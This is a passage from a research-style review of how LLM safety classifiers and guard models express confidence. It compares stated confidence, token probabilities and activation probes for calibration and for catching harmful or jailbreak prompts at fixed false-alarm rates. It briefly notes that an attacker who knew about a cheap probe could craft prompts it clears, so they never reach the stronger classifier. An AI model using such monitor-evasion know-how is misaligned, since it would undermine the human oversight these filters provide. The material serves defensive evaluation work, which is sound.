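The argument that a grade can't hurt depends on the labels staying the same when a prompt also asks for confidence. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They gave 16 language models three labelling tasks, with and without a line asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. Over the 48 comparisons, the median change in accuracy was +0.2 points, and the median absolute change was 1.7 points.

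Accuracy changed most on the task closest to moderation, a six-way classification of implicit hate speech. It rose for 11 models and fell for five, with a median change of 3.9 points in either direction. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 6.2 points and GLM 5.3 gained 11.4. (The paper's text lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as having the largest change, but the table shows −2.6 for that model.) More labels may have changed than these net figures suggest, because a model that corrects 20 labels and gets 20 others newly wrong shows no change in accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 also answered the confidence request with a negative number on 55% of items in the main experiment.

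Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect. They tested 30 open models on eight tasks, such as judging grammar and spotting paraphrases, and average accuracy was the same with or without the confidence request. In base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, dropping the request raised the average probability of the chosen label from 0.57 to 0.62 with one prompt and from 0.60 to 0.62 with another. Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change. None of the eight tasks involved harmful content, and shifts in individual models, like those in DeepSeek and GLM, can be lost in an average over 30 models.

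Asking for confidence therefore doesn't generally make labels worse, but it can change a particular model's score by several points on the kind of text moderators care about. An operator can check for this by running the same labelled test set with and without the confidence request.

### The score behind the label

Before a language model writes its label, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. With $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ for the logit of "safe", the probability of harm is

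$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose a model gives a text logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe". The probability of "unsafe" is then $p = 7.39/(7.39+2.23) \approx 0.77$, and the model writes "unsafe". A second text gets logits of 1.1 and 1.9, so $p \approx 0.31$ and the label is "safe". An operator who sees only the labels flags just the first text. If the operator also sees the probabilities, and thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, they would flag any text with $p$ above one sixth, which includes both texts. This threshold assumes that the probabilities are roughly calibrated.

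In practice the two labels don't hold all the probability, because the model could also write something else. If "unsafe" has 0.60, "safe" has 0.18 and other tokens share the remaining 0.22, a program ignores those other tokens and computes 0.60/0.78, which is again 0.77. Liu, Fan and Fu did this for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by taking its 20 most probable first tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers among them.

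Yes-or-no labels are enough to teach a model a graded probability. Training usually penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is a proper scoring rule. If annotators marked 70% of a group of similar texts as unsafe, the model minimises its penalty on that group by giving "unsafe" a probability of 0.7. However, the labels don't show when to write "high" or "low", so a developer who wants those words has to create the targets separately.

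Reading the probability also leaves the prompt unchanged, so the verdict can't change, and the model writes nothing extra. The score can take many values, too. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) argues that a usable confidence score has to rank cases well and offer enough distinct, well-spread thresholds, which is hard for a model that writes 90 or 95 nearly every time. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) makes a similar case in statistics, where keeping a model's probabilities for all categories, rather than only its top label, improves later regressions.

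Token probabilities take a little more work to use when a guard model also names a category. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, gives category codes without confidence scores. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) compares three ways to derive them. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.77 and, after writing it, gives the code for violence a probability of 0.5. The conditional probability of violence is 0.5, and the joint probability is 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.39. The marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all outputs that include the code, such as those where it follows another code.

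Token probabilities can bunch together too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, every model's average confidence was above 95% both when its yes-or-no verdicts were right and when they were wrong. These probabilities can't be taken at face value, but they may still rank verdicts well. For example, 0.96 and 0.9996 both look like near-certainty, but their log-odds are 3.2 and 7.8, which leaves room for a threshold between them. Later sections compare such scores with stated confidence on harmful content.

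### SelfGrader: ask for a number and read them all

A written number is only one draw from the model's distribution over numbers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had model judges rate each response ten times on a scale of 1 to 10, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreak prompts without relying on a single draw. It asks a model to grade how malicious a prompt is, then reads the probability of every number the model could have written.

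Take a scale from 0 to 9. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.2, it will most likely write 7. SelfGrader instead computes the weighted average, 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.3. A second prompt asks how benign the text is, and the method reverses that grade and averages the two. With $Q$ numbers on the scale, the score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{malicious}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q-1-s_{\text{benign}})$$

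If the benign grade averages 3.1, the final score is (6.3 + 5.9)/2 = 6.1. This is above the threshold, which is the middle of the scale (here 4.5), so SelfGrader blocks the prompt. The real method uses a scale of 0 to 100 and discards the least probable numbers before averaging. Both grading prompts include graded examples, which tie the numbers to a policy.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the grader, SelfGrader let through 2.51% of attack prompts, averaged over six kinds of attack, and blocked 1.91% of harmless prompts. When they checked prompts alone, the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard let through 70% and 39% of the same attacks. The systems had different false positive rates, so these figures don't compare them on equal terms. Another system, QGuard, stopped every attack but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

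SelfGrader let fewer attacks through when its scale had more numbers. With two numbers, which makes each grade a softmax over two labels, 11.07% got through, compared with 2.51% with 101 numbers and 2.17% with 1,000. Some of that gain could come from stricter flagging, because the method sets the threshold at the middle of the scale rather than at a given false positive rate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Jev study, where finer scales did worse, because the two studies count errors differently. For Jev, a 7 in place of an 8 would be a mistake, while for SelfGrader both are above the threshold and lead to the same block. A classifier can therefore miss the exact level on a fine scale and still sort texts well into two groups.

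### Classifiers that read activations

A score can also come from further inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

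In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes as a way to monitor prompts with little compute. They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. The training labels were binary, but the probes return a continuous score.

One dangerous sentence in a long prompt may barely change an average over thousands of tokens. One version of the probe therefore scores each token, keeps a running average that gives the newest token half the weight, and reports the highest value that average reaches. For five tokens scoring 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, that value is 0.69, while the plain average is 0.42.

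The researchers compared classifiers by recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The running-average probe did better than a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's computing cost and worse than one with 9%, while adding almost no cost of its own. Retraining just the last layer of the main model did about as well as a separate classifier with 25% of the cost, at roughly 4%. (Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential, so the costs of the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative.)

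A continuous score also allows classifiers to work in stages. A probe that uses little compute clears the texts that are almost certainly harmless and passes the rest to a larger classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss in performance. The probe's threshold has to be low enough to send nearly all harmful texts to the second stage, and developers can't lower it if the probe gives only a fixed yes or no. However, the attackers in the test data did not know about the probes. An attacker who did might find harmful prompts that the probe would clear and that would therefore never reach the second stage.

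### Limits of access and wording

None of the 19 language-model interfaces that Ibrahim and Zaki used in September 2026 returned usable token probabilities, but every model in the moderation study by Bachar and colleagues did. Access to the probabilities therefore depends on the model and how it is accessed. Several of the 19 interfaces served open models, and an operator who runs a copy of an open model can read its probabilities and activations directly. For a closed model behind an interface that hides both, stated confidence may be the only graded measure of certainty available from a single answer.

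Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The label's probability then depends on that reasoning, which has often already reached a conclusion, so that probability may be close to 1 even if a second run would have produced the opposite label.

Token probabilities also vary with the prompt. In the study of laboratory tests, changing the order in the prompt altered fewer than 1.2% of labels from proprietary models and 2.6% from open ones. When Liu, Fan and Fu swapped the order of two responses, Qwen3.8-27B kept its choice only 76.6% of the time, against 93.2% for Jev. They averaged the probabilities from both orders, and a safety classifier could likewise average over a prompt that lists "safe" first and one that lists "unsafe" first. Wording can have a much larger effect than order. Without the question about benignness, SelfGrader's false positive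 rate rose from 1.91% to 29.26%, and without the graded examples, 70% of attacks got through. These effects can also alter written labels and stated confidence, but a probability can cross a finely set threshold even when the label stays the same, so an operator who edits the policy prompt has to set the threshold again.

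## Does stated certainty match the error rate in content moderation?

In the most direct test so far, stated confidence came closer to the real error rate than token probabilities did, but it was worse at distinguishing wrong verdicts from correct ones. Hu had six open general-purpose models judge the same texts and recorded, for each verdict, the confidence the model wrote on a scale from 1 to 10 and the probability of its label token. Both results held for all six models, with the match to the error rate measured by expected calibration error (ECE).

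### Two kinds of confidence in the same verdicts

Hu took 198 to 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. The benchmarks define harm differently. BeaverTails contains chatbot replies, Aegis contains prompts and conversations, and WildGuard includes jailbreak prompts. XSTest tests whether a model overreacts to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Ethics describes moral and immoral actions, ToxiChat contains offensive and inoffensive dialogue, and ToxiGen contains statements about social groups. OLMo-2-7B did not flag a ToxiGen statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B made the opposite mistake, flagging a ToxiGen sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

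Hu counted an answer as correct if it matched the benchmark's own label. As a check on those labels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 of the texts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis. Some of the "errors" on Aegis may therefore be disagreements over the right label.

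Each model decided whether to flag the content, then wrote its confidence in that verdict. To measure how well confidence ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones, Hu sorted the verdicts by confidence, kept the most confident share and computed its error rate. Averaging that error rate over all possible shares gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. If the confidence were random, the AURC would be about equal to the overall error rate.

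| Model | Error rate | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AURC, stated | AURC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0.168 | 0.097 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.086 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.305 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.329 | 0.300 |

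OLMo's stated confidence has the best ECE in the table, at 0.040, but is nearly useless for finding mistakes. Its AURC is 0.305, and random numbers would have given about 0.322. For the other models, stated confidence ranks errors, and the advantage of token probabilities is often small. For Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral and Llama, the figure for stated confidence lies inside the 95% interval around the figure for token probabilities. Hu also tried sampling five answers per text and using their agreement as the confidence. This agreement ranked errors worse than stated confidence for five models and about equally well for OLMo.

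(Hu's summary figure shows models that are 94% sure and 74% right, and the caption calls this stated confidence. The 94% must be the token probability. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the stated-confidence ECE averages only 0.11 over the six models.)

All six models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. Hu also ran GPT-5.4-mini, whose interface doesn't provide token probabilities, but its calibration columns in the leaderboard are blank. The result is therefore weak evidence about newer closed models, where stated confidence may be the only measure of certainty an operator can get.

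### How a signal can be calibrated and still rank badly

A model that states the same confidence for every verdict, like the constant 71% in the example with 150 verdicts, can have an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help find mistakes. A model can also have a high ECE and still separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives ten verdicts, eight of them right, and its token probability is 0.999 for each right verdict and 0.98 for each wrong one. Its average confidence is 99.5%, so its ECE is about 0.195, yet a threshold of 0.99 separates the two groups perfectly. The contrast is less clear-cut in real models, but written confidence tends to cluster on a few moderate values and produce many ties, while token probabilities tend to cluster near 1 but still differ in the later decimals.

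When many verdicts have the same stated confidence, an operator who raises the threshold by one step has to reject all of them at once. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) addresses this bunching by using the probabilities of the digits the model could have written, much as SelfGrader does with its grades. To reach 98% accuracy, an operator then had to reject 28.1% of the examples, compared with 39.7% when using the coarse values.

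The same paper also complicates Hu's ranking result. The gains it reports over each signal imply that stated confidence was 3.8 points ahead of token probabilities on AUROC but 1.0 point behind on the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is roughly the inverse of AURC. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found more generally that which signal looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. Hu's finding is firmer than most because the direction was the same for six models, but it rests on one ranking measure and one prompt.

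### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number, $T$. Hu chose the $T$ that gave the correct labels the highest probability on a random half of the texts, then measured ECE on the other half. Over 20 such splits, the average $T$ ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A token probability of 0.999, which has log-odds of about 6.9, falls to 0.93 with OLMo's average $T$ and to 0.68 with Llama's.

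Rescaling the token probability cut ECE 2.8- to 6.0-fold, leaving five models between 0.035 and 0.051 and Llama at 0.118. The rescaled probability had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model except OLMo, where it was 0.048 against 0.040. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Hu did not correct stated confidence in the same way. Even so, the calibration advantage of stated confidence mostly benefits operators who have no labelled texts, because about 700 were enough to remove it.

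Temperature scaling can't change which verdicts a reviewer sees. Hu simulated review by removing the half of the texts with the lowest token-probability confidence and measuring errors on the rest:

| Model | Errors, all automated | Errors, half reviewed | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 9.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 12.0 |
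| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 13.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 13.2 |

OLMo had the lowest stated-confidence ECE of the six models and gained least from review. Anyone choosing a model by ECE would have picked one that still misclassified a quarter of the texts it handled alone. Reviewing just a fifth of the texts brought Qwen2.5-32B's error rate down to 7.3%. The gains were broadly similar when Hu ranked texts within each benchmark, so they didn't come from sending one difficult benchmark to the reviewers.

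Rescaling also doesn't change any labels, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless texts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to reason before it answers, flagged 17% of them and had a token ECE of 0.109 without rescaling.

### What one average hides

Llama's token ECE was 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones. The two figures differ so much because Llama flags nearly everything with high confidence, which is correct when the text is harmful and a false alarm when it isn't. An operator doesn't know in advance which texts are harmless, so the useful figure is how often a flag is right. Llama's error rates imply that this was 52% of the time on Hu's balanced texts, barely better than the 50% expected from flagging at random.

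(Even perfect calibration would leave a gap in this breakdown. If Llama had honestly put its confidence in each flag at 52%, it would look underconfident on harmful texts and overconfident on harmless ones. The warning sign is the size and lopsidedness of the gap.)

The balanced average is misleading because real traffic is mostly harmless. If 2% of texts were harmful and Llama handled each kind as it did in the test, only about 2% of its flags would be right, and its ECE would rise from 0.37 to about 0.72. OLMo makes the opposite error and misses 54% of harmful texts, yet it would look well calibrated on the same traffic. Its token ECE was 0.310 on harmful texts and 0.063 on harmless ones, so its overall ECE would be no more than 0.07. Hu gives this breakdown only for token probabilities, but the ECE of stated confidence also depends on the mix of texts.

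Averages over benchmarks also hide differences between them. OLMo's token ECE was 0.039 on Aegis but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it passed 94% of the harmful replies. Results also depend on how the answer options are labeled, so any calibration figure for such a model applies only to the exact prompt tested. When Hu replaced the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions in Ethics that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, but its false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%.

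*Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). It builds on an earlier argument that a low expected calibration error (ECE) puts no limit on risk, because the average doesn't show where in the range of scores the errors lie. It therefore examines how confident a detector is when it misses an attack. This is more useful than ECE to an operator who reviews only doubtful verdicts, since a confident miss never reaches a reviewer.

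### Guard models

Separate research on guard model calibration almost always uses token probabilities or similar scores. Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out Ethics because the guards' policies don't cover everyday morality.

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.205 | 0.140 |
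| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.178 | 0.174 |

All four guards had a lower ECE than the average general-purpose model, though Llama-3.1-8B raises that average considerably. Aegis and WildGuard also had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks named after them. Without the overlapping benchmarks, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the general-purpose models' stated confidence on a slightly different set of texts. So a general-purpose model that writes a number from 1 to 10 can be about as well calibrated as a specialised guard with uncorrected probabilities.

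The broadest audit is an older one by Liu and colleagues, who tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. Most of the guards they examined closely gave the bulk of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average ECE was WildGuard's 14.4% on prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% on replies. ECE varied widely between benchmarks. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. One guard, built on a Mistral model, had an ECE of 3.0% on replies from Qwen and 30.1% on replies from Solar.

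Temperature scaling helped most when the guards classified replies. For prompts, Liu and colleagues had more success with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled texts. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, checks the result for bias towards one label and corrects for it. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 for a blank text. In the usual version of the method, the operator divides each label's probability by its value for the blank text and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a text's probability of "unsafe" was 0.9, it falls to 0.69. If it was 0.7, it falls to 0.37 and the verdict changes to "safe". Contextual calibration can therefore correct a bias towards one label, which temperature scaling never does, but it also changes verdicts.

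Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated than older ones, although one recent design had the best average in its own comparison. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard called LLaDA-Guard that turns the usual question round. It hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. With $\ell_u$ and $\ell_s$ for the two log-likelihoods, the probability of harm is

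$$p = \sigma(\ell_u - \ell_s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the linear probe. If the text fits the unsafe assumption better, $p$ is above one half. The idea is that every word has to count towards the verdict, so one alarming phrase is less likely to decide it alone.

LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven datasets was 0.0875. The abstract compares this with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard 8B, but the closest rival was Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model, with 0.0951. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, did worse, with 0.1274. LLaDA-Guard was well behind the best guard on some datasets, such as OpenAI's moderation data, where its ECE was 0.160 against 0.071 for Llama Guard 3. Its lead was clearer on the Brier score, with 0.085 against 0.098. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best guard at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones despite its higher average ECE, so good ranking does not guarantee good calibration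 in guards either.

The comparison included Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the IBM model that can write "high" or "low" beside its verdict. Lek and colleagues scored its probabilities, not those words. Its average ECE was 0.118, rising to 0.295 on harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. These figures don't show whether the word "high" is more reliable than the probability.

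### Unfamiliar formats

Calibration can get much worse when the same kind of harm appears in a new format. A request to leak private data might appear as a plain prompt, as a step in the log of an AI agent's actions, or as a breach of a policy the operator has just written. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested open guards on one benchmark of agent logs and two of custom policies. Every guard had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had an ECE below 10 points on ordinary prompts and replies, but between 39.5 and 49.2 on the new formats.

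They then retrained that guard on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats. For each version of a case, the training compares the guard's confidence with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. If the guard's confidence is 95% on an agent log, but it gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% when the same case is written as a prompt or a conversation, the training lowers its confidence. The training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence because an underconfident verdict can still go to a reviewer.

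| Method | Agent logs | Policy benchmark 1 | Policy benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Retrained, no calibration step | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Retrained, temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Retrained, calibration step | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Temperature scaling had an average ECE of 18.5 points, compared with 7.9 for the full method, even though the operator had fitted it on the same collection of multi-format cases. A single temperature fitted on familiar texts can be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones. Better calibration also let the guard accept 73% to 78% of cases automatically, compared with 34% to 42% without the calibration step, though the uncalibrated guard was somewhat more accurate on the fewer cases it accepted. The training cases were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to new kinds of harm.

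No expected calibration error (ECE) is reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 because the interfaces returned no token probabilities. Asking the models to state their confidence could have filled that gap, but unfortunately nobody did, even though calibration matters most for these models.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare. For Qwen3Guard-0.6B on the same OpenAI data, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5 points and Lek and colleagues report 28.8. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which could explain part of the difference. But the gap is larger than most of the improvements either paper claims, so only comparisons within one paper deserve much trust.

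Another option is to train a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on 13 datasets that the second model had not seen, and the best pairing still had an average ECE of 0.206. A threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may also give a very different false positive rate on real users' messages (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026).

### Jailbreaks

Jailbreak prompts are a hard test of calibration because they are deliberately unlike ordinary requests. On a set of these prompts, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. They cite this as a reason to doubt its reliability, but if the two figures describe the same verdicts, most of the ECE must come from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than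 the error rate, or 13.4 points. At least 21 points must therefore come from verdicts that deserved more confidence than they got. Underconfidence would send many correctly flagged jailbreaks to reviewers, which adds to their work but is much less dangerous than a confident miss.

General-purpose models can err by labeling harmful content as safe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four classifiers with the majority vote of three people on 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests. The study measured agreement with people, which its subtitle calls "calibration", and did not collect stated confidence.

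| Classifier | Flags that were right | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

When Qwen2.5-3B flagged a reply, it was right 89% of the time. But it passed nearly every reply, and about 270 of the replies were harmful, so its "no" was right only about 56% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained for this task, was right about 97% of the time when it answered "no". An operator would therefore need separate error rates for "yes, high" and "no, high". The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their prompt, so the recall figures may reflect the prompt's wording as much as the models.

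Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *ObjexMT*, measured stated confidence on jailbreaks. They gave six large models 2,817 conversations in which someone pursues a harmful goal over several turns. They told each model to name the goal in one sentence and state a confidence from 0 to 1, lowering the number if the goal was ambiguous. GPT-4.1 scored how closely each answer matched the reference goal, using a cutoff that the researchers had fitted to human judgements of 300 cases.

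The models were right 47% to 61% of the time, and their ECE ranged from 0.206 to 0.417. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 14.9% of the time and Qwen3-235B was wrong 47.7% of the time. These results are worse than any of the stated-confidence results in Hu's test, but the task is harder. A model can misname the goal of a conversation and still recognise that the conversation is harmful, so the results don't measure the error rate for safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

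Accuracy depended mostly on the type of conversation. It averaged 81% on jailbreaks written by people and 24% on a software-generated set, where the goal was much better hidden. Stated confidence would have to fall by more than 50 points from the first set to the second to match the error rate on both.

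## Does graded certainty catch more harm at a fixed false-alarm rate?

No published study seems to have tested the same safety classifier with and without "high" or "low" confidence beside its labels and compared how much harm each version caught at the same false positive rate. The closest experiment is *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023), in which researchers asked ChatGPT to rate social-media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, first with a yes or no and then with a probability. The yes-or-no answers had an F1 of 0.39 for hateful comments and 0.61 for both offensive and toxic ones. Most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, which left an operator few intermediate scores for setting a threshold.

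*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* tested the same models on a two-level and a graded scale, but for search relevance rather than harm. The models agreed with people less on the graded scale, but they rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, and most of their errors were in the middle grades. If safety classifiers behaved like this, flagging only the top grade would cause few false alarms, which is an advantage when classifiers are compared at a fixed false positive rate. This is weak evidence at best, because a relevance grade measures how relevant a passage is, not how certain the model is.

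The best available evidence comes from an Apple paper that compares stated confidence with token probabilities at a 1% false-positive rate. The paper also reports enough about the yes-or-no label to put all three on one scale, at least for one model.

### What a bare label can do at 1%

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps a classifier when false alarms have to be rare. It used nine safety test sets, some of prompts and some of chatbot replies, with about 8,500 harmless and 5,500 harmful texts in total, and six test sets for hallucination detection. The classifiers included general-purpose models such as Llama and Qwen, reasoning models and models trained for the task.

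QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team, was one of the reasoning models. When it reasoned and then gave a yes-or-no label, it flagged 79.2% of the harmful texts and 17.3% of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate was above 5% on every set, so an operator who can tolerate only 1% can't use this label as it stands.

There is one way to get a bare label down to 1%, which is to act on only a random share of the flags. This reduces recall and the false positive rate by the same factor. If the label has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, and the limit is $\alpha$, the recall that remains is

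$$R_\alpha = \alpha \cdot \frac{R}{F} = 0.01 \times \frac{0.792}{0.173} \approx 0.046$$

Random flagging is a fair baseline, though nobody would want to moderate this way. A grade adds something to QwQ's label only if it beats about 5% recall, not zero. A good grade could easily beat the baseline. In the invented example with four outputs, random flagging would give the bare label 16% recall at 1% false positives, while flagging only "unsafe, high" would give 60% recall at the same false-positive rate.

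### Stated confidence against token probabilities

For the comparison with stated confidence, Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and for a number from 0 to 100 giving its confidence in that label. They then computed two scores, one from the written number and one from the probability of the label token. They did this with reasoning on and with reasoning off, which they achieved by starting the model's output with an empty reasoning block. The figures are recall at 1% false positives, in percent:

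| Test set | Token, no reasoning | Stated, no reasoning | Token, reasoning | Stated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 39.7 | 4.7 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | 20.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | 10.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| ToxicChat | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 54.1 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
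| WildGuard, replies | 21.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| XSTest | 94.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 42.3 |
| Average, weighted by size | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, token probabilities caught three times as much harm as stated confidence and did better on all nine datasets. With reasoning, the average gap nearly closed, mainly because token probabilities lost 13.8 points while stated confidence gained 5.5. Stated confidence then did better on three datasets, and on OpenAI's moderation data, stated confidence after reasoning had the highest recall of the four scores.

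Chegini and colleagues also tested QwQ with a prompt that asked only for the label, which allows a fuller comparison:

| Score | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, prompt asks only for a label | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Token probability, prompt also asks for confidence | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| Bare label, random share of flags (calculated) | – | about 5 |

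Stated confidence after reasoning therefore caught roughly three times as much harm as the bare label could, and nearly twice as much as the token probability of a model that reasoned but wasn't asked for its confidence. Even in this comparison, the most favorable to stated confidence in these results, an operator who can read token probabilities and switch reasoning off would catch twice as much. The two prompts also differed in other wording, so the confidence request alone may not explain the increase from 8.1% to 16.8%.

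These results come from one 2025 model and one way of asking for confidence. Hu also found that token probabilities ranked verdicts better in six models, but measured this over the whole range of confidence rather than at a strict false-alarm limit. The thresholds in the Apple test also depend on few texts. An average-sized safety set in that test has about 940 harmless texts, so the 1% limit allows nine false alarms, and a few high-scoring harmless texts can change recall a lot.

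### Why recall can be exactly zero

The two scores ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it, where 1 means the same order. Yet on XSTest without reasoning, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one score caught 94.9% of the harmful replies and the other caught none. Such a gap is possible because recall at that rate depends only on the few texts with the highest scores, while rank correlation covers all of them.

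Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless texts, so the limit allows ten false alarms. The classifier gives its highest score, "unsafe" at 100, to half of the harmful texts and 30 of the harmless ones. Even the strictest threshold, which flags only texts with that score, produces 30 false alarms, or 3%. The classifier can stay within the limit only by flagging nothing, which gives a recall of zero. Token probabilities seldom tie, so a threshold on them could flag some of those 30 harmless texts without flagging them all.

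A recorded recall of zero can therefore make a score look worse than it is. In this example, acting on a random third of the top group would give a recall of about 17% at 1% false positives, because the group still has a much higher share of harm than the traffic as a whole. An operator with a 3% limit could act on the whole group and catch half of the harm.

Performance at a fixed false-alarm rate depends less on the number of confidence levels than on which texts receive the top one. A classifier with only "high" and "low" can do well at a 1% false-alarm rate if it rates very few harmless texts "high", while one with a hundred levels can fail if it outputs 100 too often. In practice, though, models use so few values that the top group is often large.

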